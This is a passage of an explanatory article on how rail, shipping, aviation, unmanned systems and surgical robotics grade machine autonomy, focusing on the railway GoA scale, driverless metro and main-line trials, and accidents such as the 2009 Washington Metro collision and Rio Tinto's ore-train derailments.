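# How Rail, Shipping, Aviation, Unmanned Systems and Surgical Robotics Grade Autonomy

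## What an autonomy grade records, and why five industries wanted one

An autonomy grade is a label for how much of a job a machine does without a person. Railway engineers, shipping regulators, aviation authorities, designers of unmanned military vehicles and surgical researchers have all had to decide whether to use such labels, and they reached different answers. Their experience is now also relevant to AI developers and regulators, who have to say how much an AI agent (software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks) may do on its own.

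The industries differ widely in how people work with machines that don't need continuous manual control. On an unattended metro line, a train closes its doors, leaves the platform and runs to the next station with no staff on board. An airliner on autopilot holds its course and height while two pilots sit at the controls. In some operating theatres, a robot mills a patient's knee or hip bone for an implant while the surgeon watches a monitor and the cutting tool.

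A metro engineer would immediately grade the train GoA4, the top of the railways' Grade of Automation scale. The American rule on who commands an airliner, eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it, however much automation is on board, and gives the airliner no grade. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) puts the bone-milling robot in the highest grade that any cleared surgical robot had reached. But it also reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, on the ground that every system it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control and so has no autonomy.

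### Four facts behind one label

The descriptions conflict partly because they refer to different things. Capability is what a machine can do without restrictions. Authority is what it may do in service, which depends on its permission and on how far its controls let it act on the brakes, the rudder or the cutter. Supervision means watching a function that someone or something else performs, with the ability to step in. Responsibility means answering for the outcome.

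The Docklands Light Railway, a London metro that opened in 1987, has technology capable of more than it is given authority to do. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, places the line nominally at GoA3, which means no driver but a member of staff on the train. The line's designers also equipped it to run unattended, so its technology could support GoA4. On that account, raising the grade would require a decision about staff rather than a new kind of train.

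Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, an article for the vertical-flight magazine *Vertiflite*, distinguishes supervising from observing by the ability and willingness to intervene. People on Earth see what a vehicle on Mars did some minutes ago, so they can observe a manoeuvre but cannot supervise it. Newman adds that the supervisor may be a machine.

In 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. The code defines an "agent" as a human or a piece of software that performs or supervises a control action, so one program could steer a ship while another supervises it. Whoever applies for approval of a ship should list which agents perform its automated functions, which agents supervise them, and where those agents are. A human master is still responsible for the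 ship "regardless of the mode of operation" and should have the means to intervene.

Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, thinks this arrangement has become a trap in aviation. In a 2026 conference talk, covered in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026), she said that a pilot can delegate authority to automation, and take it back, but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". A pilot who is responsible for what the automation does has to monitor it closely enough to catch a rare failure and take over at once. People do this badly, as Pritchett pointed out, citing a 1951 National Research Council report. Monitoring is also work, and a grade that counts only the tasks the machine has taken over leaves it out.

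The word "responsibility" is also ambiguous. UITP's *Automated metros*, a page by the international public transport association, explains the railway grades by which functions are the responsibility of staff and which are the responsibility of "the system itself". Here the word means performing the task, not being legally accountable for it. The table behind the railway grades, which the Office of Rail and Road reprints, mixes the two senses. An S marks a function that a technical system performs. An X marks a function for which staff are responsible, though a note allows a technical system to perform it for them. A metro could therefore automate some functions and keep the same grade.

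These distinctions make the dispute over the surgical robot look smaller, though they do not resolve it. According to a digest of the FDA filing for the robot's knee application, published by the medical-software firm Innolitics, the surgeon first uses a planning workstation to position the implant on a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy. A separate mechanical arm then carries out the plan. The robot has the capability to cut bone but the authority to do so only within the surgeon's plan, and the surgeon both supervises the cutting and is responsible for it. The FDA's "no autonomy" is defensible if it refers to who is responsible for the operation, but it is hard to square with the cutting itself, which the machine does while the surgeon watches.

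### Who does what, and within what limits

A few more terms recur across the industries. To illustrate them, suppose a small cargo ship shuttles across a bay. Software steers it and keeps it clear of traffic, an engineer on board looks after the machinery, and an operator ashore supervises the steering. This division of tasks between people and machines is the ship's function allocation. The operator works in a remote operations centre, a site off the ship from which people run or supervise some of its functions. If the operator takes over the steering from the software, that is an override.

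The same ship might cross open water autonomously, then come into its berth under remote control over the last few hundred metres. These two modes of operation have different function allocations, which makes it awkward to give the ship a single grade.

The operational envelope is the stated conditions and limits within which the whole ship may operate, such as the area, traffic, weather and quality of the radio link. IMO distinguishes it from the narrower limits of each system on board. If fog blocks a camera's view, the camera is outside its own limits, but the ship remains inside its envelope as long as the radar and other systems can continue safely. IMO calls this a degraded state.

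A ship that can no longer stay inside its envelope should enter a fallback state, a safe condition its designers chose in advance. In a quiet bay, that might mean stopping and holding position. The ship should alert the crew and the remote operators when it enters the fallback state, and contingency plans apply if it cannot maintain that state. Under the code, each automated system should also be able to detect whether it is within its own limits. Pritchett complains that most aviation automation cannot do this, so the human supervisor has to notice the problem unaided.

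### What each industry needed

Metro authorities wanted a grade for procurement. IEC (2025), the current edition of an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for urban rail control systems, belongs to a series whose stated purpose is to give a transport authority a baseline specification for its request for proposals. The series covers everything from non-automated lines at GoA1 to unattended ones at GoA4. A city ordering a new line has to tell bidders early whether there will be a driver, because much of the design depends on it, and a short label that every supplier reads the same way is very useful at that stage. The market is large. By UITP's count, 48 cities had at least one fully automated metro line at the end of 2020.

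Buyers of unmanned vehicles also needed a language for specifications, but their machines do not run on a guideway between known stations. A working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed a framework for this called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). *Terminology for Specifying the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems* (Huang, 2004) set out the group's common terms for air, ground and water vehicles, with extensions for the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II*, by Huang and Messina, later added the framework's models, which were intended for use throughout a vehicle's life but especially when a buyer writes requirements.

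Shipping wanted grades for a legal review. The international conventions assume a minimum crew on board, so a rule may make no sense, or may accidentally forbid something, when some crew positions are moved ashore or eliminated. U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) recounts that, from 2018, IMO's safety, legal and facilitation committees each reviewed the instruments they were responsible for to work out how these could handle autonomous ships. The committees needed a few standard hypothetical ships to test each rule against, and a short list of degrees of autonomy provided these. IMO wrote the function-based code of 2026 for a different task, approving actual ships. The code's test for an autonomous ship is whether autonomous or remote technology augments or replaces functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform, so more automation alone does not make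 a ship autonomous.

In surgery the demand came mostly from researchers. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) noted that surgical robots, unlike cars, had no universal standard for autonomy. Lee and colleagues wanted a classification both to see where the technology was heading and to prepare for regulating it. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) argue that an operating room is safe only when someone has named, evaluated and governed the autonomy of every tool in it. The FDA has so far regulated surgical robots without an autonomy scale, and Lee and colleagues found that it puts them all in the same moderate-risk class.

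Aviation authorities have to decide whether a particular function, such as automatic landing, is safe to use in particular conditions. A grade for the whole aircraft would not help them much with that, though such grades have been proposed. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes a set of aviation levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (autonomous), and Newman mentions several more.

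Much of this work descends from two schemes developed outside the five industries. The first is a ten-step scale by the human-factors researcher Thomas Sheridan. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) presents a version that runs from full control by an operator to a computer that ignores the operator. The second is the car industry's scale from Level 0 to Level 5, in which the human has primary control up to Level 2 and the automation has it from Level 3 upwards.

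### Three positions, and where they part

Metros use a single scale, which gives the whole system one grade from an ordered list. The bidder, the city and the safety inspector can all use that grade, and it lets people compare lines in different countries. A single scale works best where the systems are similar and tend to take over human tasks in the same order.

Unmanned vehicles are hard to rank on a single scale. Suppose one robot crosses an empty car park with no help, and another crosses rubble with occasional help from its operator. To rank them, somebody has to decide how much difficulty offsets how much help. A multi-axis framework avoids that decision by scoring the properties separately, but the result can no longer be expressed in one word. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang examines how metrics on three axes might be used to specify requirements,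 measure performance, and judge safety and risk.

Under function-by-function approval, a regulator assigns no overall grade. It permits each automated function within stated limits and records who performs and supervises it. Newman's article is about terminology rather than certification, but it contains a good argument for this approach. Newman holds that autonomy is all or nothing for any one task, depending on whether anybody supervises it, and that what people call partial autonomy is a mixture of supervised and unsupervised tasks. A user may trust a drone to take off, navigate and land by itself in calm weather but still supervise it through the harder parts of a mission. Since the user grants the autonomy at the time of use, the designer cannot fix it in advance.

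Taken strictly, this definition would mean that a GoA4 metro stopped being autonomous whenever a controller was watching and ready to halt it, which would be of little use to a city drawing up a tender. Newman does accept the phrase "levels of automation", and so objects to grading autonomy, not to grading in general.

The three positions can be tested by asking whether different assessors give the same machine the same grade, whether the grade indicates anything about safety, and whether a regulator can attach rules to it. Grading may be inconsistent, since Lee and colleagues and Gumbs and colleagues put robotic bone milling one grade apart on similar scales. Lee and colleagues favour a scale but concede that it cannot fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure. The Office of Rail and Road does not treat a higher grade as either safer or more dangerous. It expects any technical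 system that replaces a person to perform at least as safely as the person did.

A single scale is most useful for setting rules. In Britain, anyone planning a railway at GoA2 or above must carry out a comprehensive risk assessment, and the regulator lists further factors for unattended passenger trains at GoA4. IMO instead attaches its requirements to functions, modes and the operational envelope. In one of its examples, a company adds a second ship to a remote operations centre approved to control one. The first ship has the same software and crew, so any grade for the whole ship would stay the same. But the operators ashore now have two ships to look after, and the approval may need another review.

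## Driverless metros: grades based on which staff tasks the system takes over

A single scale is easiest to justify for metros, because running a train involves much the same tasks in Paris as in Singapore. Engineers could therefore list the tasks once and define each grade by which ones staff still do. UITP defined the original grades and IEC later adopted them, according to *Future issues and challenges*, an article in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur.

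### Five grades and twelve functions

IEC sets out the grades in two standards with the same main title. IEC's *Railway applications* (2014) deals with train control systems, and the main changes that IEC lists for the 2025 edition do not concern the grades. IEC's *Railway applications* (2009) deals with the safety of trains that have no driver. In both, a grade describes how staff and the technical system share responsibility for the basic functions of running a train:

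- GoA0, on-sight operation: the driver has full responsibility, and no system has to check what the driver does.
- GoA1, non-automated operation: the driver accelerates, brakes and watches the track, while a system checks that the driver obeys the signals and speed limits.
- GoA2, semi-automated operation: the system accelerates and brakes. The driver stays in the front cab to watch the track and stop the train if there is a hazard, and staff are responsible for a safe departure from each station.
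- GoA3, driverless operation: nobody watches the track from the front, but a member of staff is on board.
- GoA4, unattended operation: the train has no operating staff on board.

Behind these descriptions is a table of twelve functions, given here as it stands in the 2009 standard.

| Function | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure a safe route | Staff (system may control points) | System | System | System | System |
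| Keep trains safely apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Ensure a safe speed | Staff | Staff, with some checks by system | System | System | System |
| Accelerate and brake | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
| Avoid hitting obstacles | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Avoid hitting people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Control passenger doors | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
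| Prevent injuries between cars, or between platform and train | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Ensure it is safe to start | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Put trains in and out of operation | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Supervise the train's condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detect and manage emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control centre staff, or both |

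As the grade rises, functions pass from the staff to the system and never back, so anyone who knows that a line is GoA2 can list the minimum its equipment must do. If each of the twelve functions could belong to either staff or system, there would be 4,096 possible allocations, but the IEC names only five.

The steps are not equal. The system takes over two functions at GoA1, two more at GoA2, at least two more at GoA3 and as many as six more at GoA4. Copies of the table also differ. The Office of Rail and Road's reprint leaves acceleration and braking with the staff at GoA2, which looks like a copying error, since IEC's definition of that grade includes automatic driving.

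For GoA4, IEC requires only that no operating staff are on the train, and it lets people in a control centre handle emergencies. Techniques de l'Ingénieur overstates this when it describes GoA4 as driving with no human intervention or supervision.

### Why buyers and operators like the scale

IEC's *Railway applications* (2025) belongs to a series with a catalogue of functions, and the grade a buyer chooses determines which are mandatory and which are optional. If a city asks for GoA4, bidders who follow the catalogue should all offer at least the functions that are mandatory for that grade. Countries in the European standards body CENELEC had until the end of May 2026 to adopt IEC's current edition, and they have until May 2028 to withdraw national standards that conflict with it.

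Phrases like "full automation" are less precise than the IEC grades, as coverage of the Washington Metro shows. In June 2025, the city's Metrorail network finished restoring automatic driving on all its lines, which the local broadcaster WTOP reported in *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines*. Every train still had an operator, who worked the doors, made announcements and watched the track. Ten months later, WTOP's *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line* (2026) described a $913 million project leading to trains with no driver. On the IEC scale, the earlier change was a return to GoA2, and the later plan is for GoA3 or GoA4. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority also uses these grades in its presentation *Rail Modernization Program*, which compares the network with GoA3 and GoA4 lines elsewhere.

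Operators also have commercial reasons to care about the top grade, which Marc-André Klemenz and Florian Norrenbrock, consultants at DB International, describe in *Automated Metros: Where is the driver?* (2014). With no drivers to schedule, controllers can add trains when a stadium empties and remove them afterwards. A train can also reverse at the end of the line as soon as passengers have got on and off, without waiting for a driver to change ends. Klemenz and Norrenbrock estimated that train control for GoA3 costs about 5% more than for GoA2, with GoA4 adding another 10%, and cited studies that put the saving in operating costs at 50%. These estimates have little supporting data, but they show how buyers can use the grades to compare prices.

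### The equipment behind the grades

Metro engineers separate automatic train operation (ATO), which drives the train, from automatic train protection (ATP), which enforces safety limits. For example, IEC treats applying the emergency brake when a train exceeds its limit as safety-related, but not holding the train within a few kilometres an hour of its target speed.

On a modern line, each train works out its own position and reports it continuously. The control system sends back a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. Equipment on the train then calculates the highest speed from which it could still stop before that point, using a safe braking model that allows for a combination of worst-case conditions and equipment failures. If the train exceeds that speed, the protection system brakes it. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train within this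 limit, so a fault in the driving software should cause a late or uncomfortable journey but not a collision.

In a simplified calculation, a train moving at speed *v* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, where *t* is the delay before its brakes act and *a* is the guaranteed rate at which they then slow it. At 72 km/h (20 metres per second), with a two-second delay and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, that distance is 40 + 200 = 240 metres. At half the speed, it is 70 metres.

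Engineers call this arrangement communications-based train control. Older signalling divides the track into fixed blocks and keeps a train out of any block that another train occupies, even if most of the block is empty. With continuous position reports, a train can follow another at little more than its own stopping distance. Klemenz and Norrenbrock list this shorter gap between trains as a benefit of driverless operation. But they note that new lines now tend to get communications-based control even when they have drivers, so much of this benefit comes from the signalling and is available at GoA2.

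Neither ATO nor ATP can detect a person who has fallen off a platform. Up to GoA2 the driver watches for this, but from GoA3 the line needs another way to detect or prevent it. IEC's safety standard describes two main arrangements for stations. The platform can be enclosed by a wall with doors that line up with the train's, or left open and fitted with detection systems. Between stations, the options include fences, intrusion detectors, and obstacle detectors on the train or beside the track.

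The last component is the operations control centre, where staff supervise and manage the line. It matters more at higher grades, because controllers take over much of what staff on the train used to do when something went wrong. Klemenz and Norrenbrock therefore include extra control-centre staff in their GoA4 costs, along with a radio network that can carry live video from the trains.

### Taking one line from GoA2 to GoA4

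Suppose a city wants to run its GoA2 metro with nobody on board. ATO already drives the trains and ATP already keeps them apart, so the city still has to replace staff for the tasks in the bottom eight rows of the function table. The Office of Rail and Road's principles for unattended trains show what has to replace the staff in each case, and what should happen when the replacement fails or detects a problem.

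| Staff task at GoA2 | Replacement at GoA4 | When something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for obstacles | Detectors on the train, where necessary and practicable, that look further ahead as speed rises | The train brakes automatically. An authorised person must record the cause and its resolution before the train moves again. |
| Watch for people on the track | Platform barriers or detectors, and alarms on access routes | Unattended running stops while controllers know or suspect that someone is on the track. |
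| Control the doors | Equipment that releases the doors only when the train is stationary, braked and correctly positioned | Obstructed doors reopen. After a set number of attempts, they stay open until an authorised person resets them. |
| Prevent injuries at the platform edge and check that it is safe to leave | Proof that the doors are shut, the gap is clear and no alarm is active | The train cannot start. If a detector trips as it leaves, it makes an emergency stop and no train may follow it into the platform. |
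| Put trains in and out of service | Automatic checks for alarms, open doors and maintenance restrictions, and a thorough check for remaining passengers | A train that fails the checks cannot enter service, and one that may still have passengers cannot go to the depot. |
| Supervise the train's condition | Automatic fault reports and derailment detection | A derailed train brakes and alerts controllers. For other serious faults, controllers choose between an immediate stop and withdrawal at the next opportunity. |
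| Handle emergencies | Two-way voice links in every carriage, cameras, fire alarms and a prepared evacuation plan | A passenger alarm holds a train in the platform. Between stations, controllers direct the train to the next suitable stopping point. |

Most entries in the last column end with a step that a person must take. The system can stop the train automatically, but after an obstacle alarm or a repeated door fault, a person must confirm that it is safe to continue. Under GoA4, trains run without staff on board, but staff still make the decisions that depend on finding out what happened.

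A train that has broken down may also need a driver again. The Office of Rail and Road allows a trained person to drive it slowly from a console on board, or from a control room with a clear view of the track ahead. Another train can rescue it. If unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, a train has to cover the whole line before unattended trains carry passengers again. This may be a GoA4 train with no passengers, running slowly enough to stop for anything it detects.

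Drivers also notice damaged track, bad weather and passengers behaving strangely. These tasks are not in the function table, so an operator who automated only its twelve functions could miss them. The Office of Rail and Road asks operators to consider who or what will do them once the driver has gone, and suggests cameras at critical places and detection equipment on trains.

Evacuation is probably the hardest staff task for the system to take over. Klemenz and Norrenbrock conclude that unattended operation is safer because it removes human error, yet they concede that staff on board could significantly increase passenger safety in an emergency. Both could be true, since a driver may cause some kinds of accident and help people survive others, but Klemenz and Norrenbrock don't give figures that would show which effect is larger.

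### What the British regulator does with a grade

The Office of Rail and Road does not tell operators which grade to choose. From GoA2 upwards, an operator needs a risk assessment. It should cover how far a driver, an attendant or the system alone performs each function in the table, and what controls will keep the train safe. If trains cross from a GoA4 area into one with a lower grade, the operator must also manage the handover with suitable equipment, rules and infrastructure.

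The legal duty to assess the risks comes from general workplace safety regulations of 1999 and railway safety regulations of 2006, both older than IEC's 2009 standard, rather than from the grade. In practice, the grade shows which guidance applies. At GoA4, the guidance ranges from door sensors to the physical separation of unattended trains from others in a shared depot. Much of this guidance uses "shall", although the regulator presents the whole document as additional factors to consider.

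IEC's safety standard covers only GoA3 and GoA4, so it applies to a new line planned without drivers but not to a GoA2 line. When a city converts an old line, the safety regulator decides whether to apply the standard. The standard lists hazards but does not require a safeguard against every one. The transport authority and its regulator decide which risks are tolerable after an analysis of the particular line.

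Existing lines need that analysis because they were built with such different levels of automation. Glasgow's Subway began in the nineteenth century as a wholly manual railway. The Office of Rail and Road recounts that the Subway's operator has undertaken a programme to make it capable of unattended running, including new signalling, new trains, a new control centre and platform barriers. The Docklands Light Railway was designed with that capability from the start.

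### A grade does not measure how well the protection works

The function table records that a system keeps trains apart, but not how often that system fails. Failures on the Washington Metro have shown how much this can matter.

On 22 June 2009, a train on Washington's Red Line hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, according to the Washington Examiner's *Metro board votes to automate Red Line fully with driverless trains*. The network was designed for automatic driving with an operator in the cab, which corresponds to GoA2. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) examined why the train protection had not worked.

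The failure was in a track circuit, a device that detects trains electrically. A transmitter sends a signal through a stretch of rail to a receiver. When a train is there, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the receiver loses the signal, and the control system treats the track as occupied. At Fort Totten, METRO Magazine reported, the transmitter also generated a spurious signal that bypassed the rails and mimicked the valid one. The receiver picked up the spurious signal, so the system failed to detect the train standing there. It commanded the train behind to proceed until the impact, instead of sending the speed commands that the NTSB describes as appropriate for keeping the two trains apart.

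The NTSB found that the probable cause was faulty track circuit modules and the failure of the operator, WMATA, to make sure that staff used a better track circuit test across the network. Engineers had developed the test after near-collisions at Rosslyn in 2005, and it would have found the fault before the accident.

The line's grade did not change when the circuit failed. WMATA returned to manual driving for fifteen years, in effect moving from GoA2 to GoA1, but this was not a direct remedy because the system is responsible for keeping trains apart at both grades. The circuits and the testing still needed fixing. Operators may have been more alert when driving manually, which would be a reasonable ground for caution.

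IEC can fairly reply to this objection that the grade was never meant to measure reliability. The 2025 edition of its standard leaves the safety level of each function to a separate risk analysis for each application. This reply holds as long as buyers and regulators ask for both the analysis and the grade.

They also need to know when the protection is switched off. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Protection ATP Cut Out Inspection* (2026) checked whether staff had followed the rules for running trains with ATP cut out. During such a trip, a train on a GoA2 line lacks the protection that the line's grade implies.

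WMSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the commission reviewed the safety certification for Washington's return to automatic driving line by line, though all the lines were returning to the same grade. It gave its concurrence for the Red Line in 2024 and for each of the others in 2025. The commission's 2025 audits also found that Metrorail lacked a reliable radio system and did not have enough rail traffic controllers. At GoA2, an operator on the train can still speak to passengers and lead them out. On the unattended Red Line that WMATA is now planning, passengers in a stopped train would depend on the communications link and on a controller being free to answer.

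## Main-line and freight railways: the metro grades on open track

A metro operator can keep people and objects off the track with tunnels, fences and platform doors, but most main lines have little of this protection. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation* (Gurnik, Matowicki et al., 2026) describes regional lines where a driverless train faces mixed freight and passenger traffic, ageing infrastructure, no barriers beside the rails, and frequent unprotected level crossings. Main lines use the same five grades as metros, but a main-line train at GoA3 or GoA4 has to detect obstacles that a metro would keep off the track.

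### From detecting an obstacle to stopping

The European Train Control System (ETCS), the EU's common signalling system, keeps trains apart and within their speed limits. Gurnik and colleagues point out that it was not designed to detect obstacles. A GoA4 train on open track therefore needs sensors, a precise position, a digital map of the line, and software that turns detected objects into limits the existing equipment can follow.

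In 2025, the Dutch passenger operator NS and the train builder CAF tried this between Hengelo and Enschede, on a busy line with ordinary traffic. Their train carried no passengers. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of automatically stabling a train*, explain how it dealt with a possible obstacle:

1. From the moment it starts up, the train works out its position from transponders on the track, which its digital map records.
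2. A stereo camera takes ten pictures a second, and a neural network picks out people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops.
3. Software estimates the distance to each object by comparing the camera's two images. It also traces the track ahead, to establish how far the object is from the rails.
4. If the object is on the track or within half a metre of it, the software ends the train's movement authority there, as a red signal would. An object between half a metre and 1.5 metres away leads to a lower speed limit instead.
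5. The driving software slows the train to respect the new limit. If an obstacle is within 15 metres, or the camera system fails, the train brakes fully.
6. Once the object has gone, the software keeps the restriction for a short time and then lifts it.

A driver would also notice if the train hit something. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) lists this as a task for automatic trains, which must detect that they have struck or run over an object and respond appropriately.

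The Dutch system's main weakness was its short detection range. In daylight tests with the train standing still, the stereo camera reliably detected a person at up to 50 metres. A second set of sensors, including a laser scanner, reached 70 metres, but the team did not use it on the moving train. Braakman and colleagues assumed a one-second delay and a braking rate of 1.1 metres per second squared. On those assumptions, the train needs 247 metres to stop from 80 km/h and about 580 metres from the line's speed limit of 125 km/h. With 50 metres of warning, it could stop in time from about 34 km/h.

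The test train ran much faster than 34 km/h between stations, with a safety driver on board. For a train without a safety driver, Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h outside stations and yards, which is very slow for a main line. Railway Pro's *GoA4 shunting locomotive demonstration* describes a freight locomotive near Breda that detected obstacles at up to 500 metres, so the 50-metre limit is specific to one prototype.

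### How good is a human driver?

A driverless train can be as safe as a train with a driver without stopping for every obstacle. Under European approval rules, an applicant can compare a new system with one that has already proved acceptably safe. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that the human driver can serve as the reference for this comparison. They consider obstacle detection the driver's hardest function to replace.

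Drivers see much further than the Dutch camera by day. In German field experiments cited by Tagiew and Balaji, drivers typically detected a person at 240 metres, or at 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket. The Dutch team's dummy wore a reflective vest, so 400 metres is the fairer comparison. At night, the drivers' detection distance fell below 60 metres with or without a jacket. The Dutch trial included no night runs, so it can't show how the camera compares with a driver in the dark.

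Drivers also often can't stop in time for an obstacle they have seen. At the Dutch train's braking rate, a driver travelling at 80 km/h who spotted someone 240 metres ahead would just fail to stop in time. Tagiew and Balaji also cite accident data from one European region, in which drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (confidence interval 16% to 40%) and 12% in all conditions. Both figures are low enough to suggest that a machine could match a driver while being far from perfect.

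Regulators would still need to know how often drivers miss an obstacle. Tagiew and Balaji describe a public dataset of 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers in simulators. It includes reaction times and distances, but the cleaned data omit the number of obstacles the drivers missed. Comparison with a human driver is a sensible basis for approval, but human drivers' performance is still poorly measured.

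### European rules stop at GoA2

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1695* (European Commission, 2023), which governs signalling on EU railways, introduced full specifications for automatic operation at GoA2. Suppliers can build equipment to these specifications and expect it to work with other companies' products. *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic* (Kampík, 2026), a presentation from April 2026, still placed both the specifications and the legislation at GoA2. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (European Commission, 2026), took effect the following month and added test procedures for automatic operation.

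The 2023 regulation also sets out a procedure for technology that its specifications do not cover. Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, can submit an innovation to the Commission and explain how it departs from the rules. The Commission then asks the EU's rail agency for an opinion and may ask for specifications and an assessment method. Europe's Rail has drafted and tested specifications for GoA3 and GoA4, but Braakman and colleagues say a common GoA4 standard is still at an early stage.

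Even GoA2 is new to some main lines. Siemens Mobility first demonstrated automatic driving over ETCS on a Finnish main line in 2026, and the train stopped within 30 to 80 centimetres of its target from 100 km/h, according to Railway News' *Siemens Mobility Completes GoA2 ETCS Stops with High Accuracy in Finland* (2026).

### What the trials found

The Dutch train completed 49 GoA4 runs between June and September 2025, covering about 392 km. It drove to a timetable, coupled to other trains and shut itself down. Early on, the safety driver had to step in when the train lost its position or would not restart after a station stop. Once the team had fixed the early faults, the driver no longer had to intervene for obstacles, and the system missed no obstacles in the tests. But the team tested its response to a dummy on the track only at 20 km/h, in dry weather and daylight. The trial also left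 out equipment failures and emergencies, when a GoA4 metro still relies most on people. No Dutch shunting yard has ETCS, so the engineers adapted the train to the older national train protection system instead.

The Czech signalling company AŽD carried passengers on its experimental railcar EDITA for more than 3,000 km between April and October 2025, at up to 60 km/h, on the rural line from Kopidlno to Dolní Bousov. The railcar stopped for a herd of sheep, a hare, a doe and a car that had ignored the stop signal at a level crossing. AŽD recorded no technical malfunctions in the software or control, and says the train stopped only for real obstacles. This is encouraging evidence about false alarms, but 3,000 km is too short a distance to show how often the system would miss something dangerous, and the only account of the results comes from the company that built it.

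AŽD also puts detectors beside the track, which can monitor a level crossing before the train is close enough to do so. According to Kampík, the detector finds an obstacle in less than 0.6 seconds, and the signalling system then limits the train to 10 km/h before the crossing. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) notes that national authorities may set different minimum sizes for the obstacles such detectors must find, so two trains at the same grade may have to stop for different things.

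In September 2026, Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn reported that a passenger train had prepared itself for service, left its depot and travelled to its first station without a driver. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* concludes that fully automatic driving on open railways is feasible. The announcement gives no speeds, distances or detection rates, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that the sequence can work on a test train. Claij (2026) points out in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* that CAF and NS had already shown a similar trip from yard to station in 2023.

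### Japan adds half a grade

Japan has added a grade, GoA2.5, between GoA2 and GoA3. The train drives itself, but a member of staff in the front cab can make an emergency stop. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, notes that neither the IEC standard nor its Japanese counterpart defines this grade. The ministry's study group on automatic driving met from 2018 to 2022, and its basic requirement was that automatic trains should be at least as safe as existing ones.

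The railway company JR Kyushu wanted GoA2.5 because it expected trouble recruiting drivers as the population fell. Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu Launches Driverless Trains on Kashii Line* explains that the person in the cab does not need a driver's licence. JR Kyushu scheduled regular service to start in March 2024 on the Kashii Line, a 25-kilometre route near Fukuoka with 16 stations and 46 level crossings. It has since planned to extend the system to parts of the Kagoshima and Nippo main lines by late 2027, at a cost of about ¥3 billion, according to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu to Expand Driverless Train Operations*.

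Cost mattered too. Hiraguri (2022), of Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, describes an automatic driving system that builds on train protection equipment JR Kyushu already used. The aim was to keep rural lines affordable, and a fully enclosed railway with platform doors would have been too expensive.

GoA2.5 is very close to GoA2 in the IEC function table, since a person at the front still has to stop the train in an emergency. The main change is that person's qualifications, which the table does not record. For JR Kyushu, this change is the purpose of the grade because it determines whom the company can hire. The number "2.5" suggests a train halfway between two amounts of automation, although the difference is largely in who sits in the cab. This weakens the case for taking the new grade as evidence that a single scale is easy to extend.

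### Rio Tinto's ore trains

The main working example of GoA4 outside metros is AutoHaul, which the mining company Rio Tinto uses to run driverless iron ore trains in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. Mining Monthly's *Train rescue nearly ends in disaster for Rio Tinto* puts its cost at $1.4 billion. The trains run on long lines, including one that runs 166 km from the Gudai-Darri mine.

Running AutoHaul's trains is easier than running driverless passenger trains on a public main line. ICT Career's *Driverless train derails*, about the 2023 derailment of an AutoHaul train, noted that only Rio Tinto used the line. Ore trains also have no passenger doors to control, platform gaps to guard or people to evacuate, so several of IEC's twelve functions hardly apply.

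News reports describe four accidents in under two years:

- In September 2022, the rear wagons of a loaded train derailed on the Gudai-Darri line, as Mining Review's *Authority investigates driverless vehicle accident* reported.
- In June 2023, 30 wagons derailed. The national rail safety regulator's first indications were that the onboard safety systems had worked, according to Trains' *Investigation begins after autonomous ore train derails in Australia* (2023).
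- In February 2024, an empty train with about 38 wagons derailed, as Engineering News' *Empty Rio Tinto iron ore train derails in Western Australia* reported.
- In May 2024, a train hit a broken-down ore train that it had come to recover. The impact derailed 22 wagons, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*.

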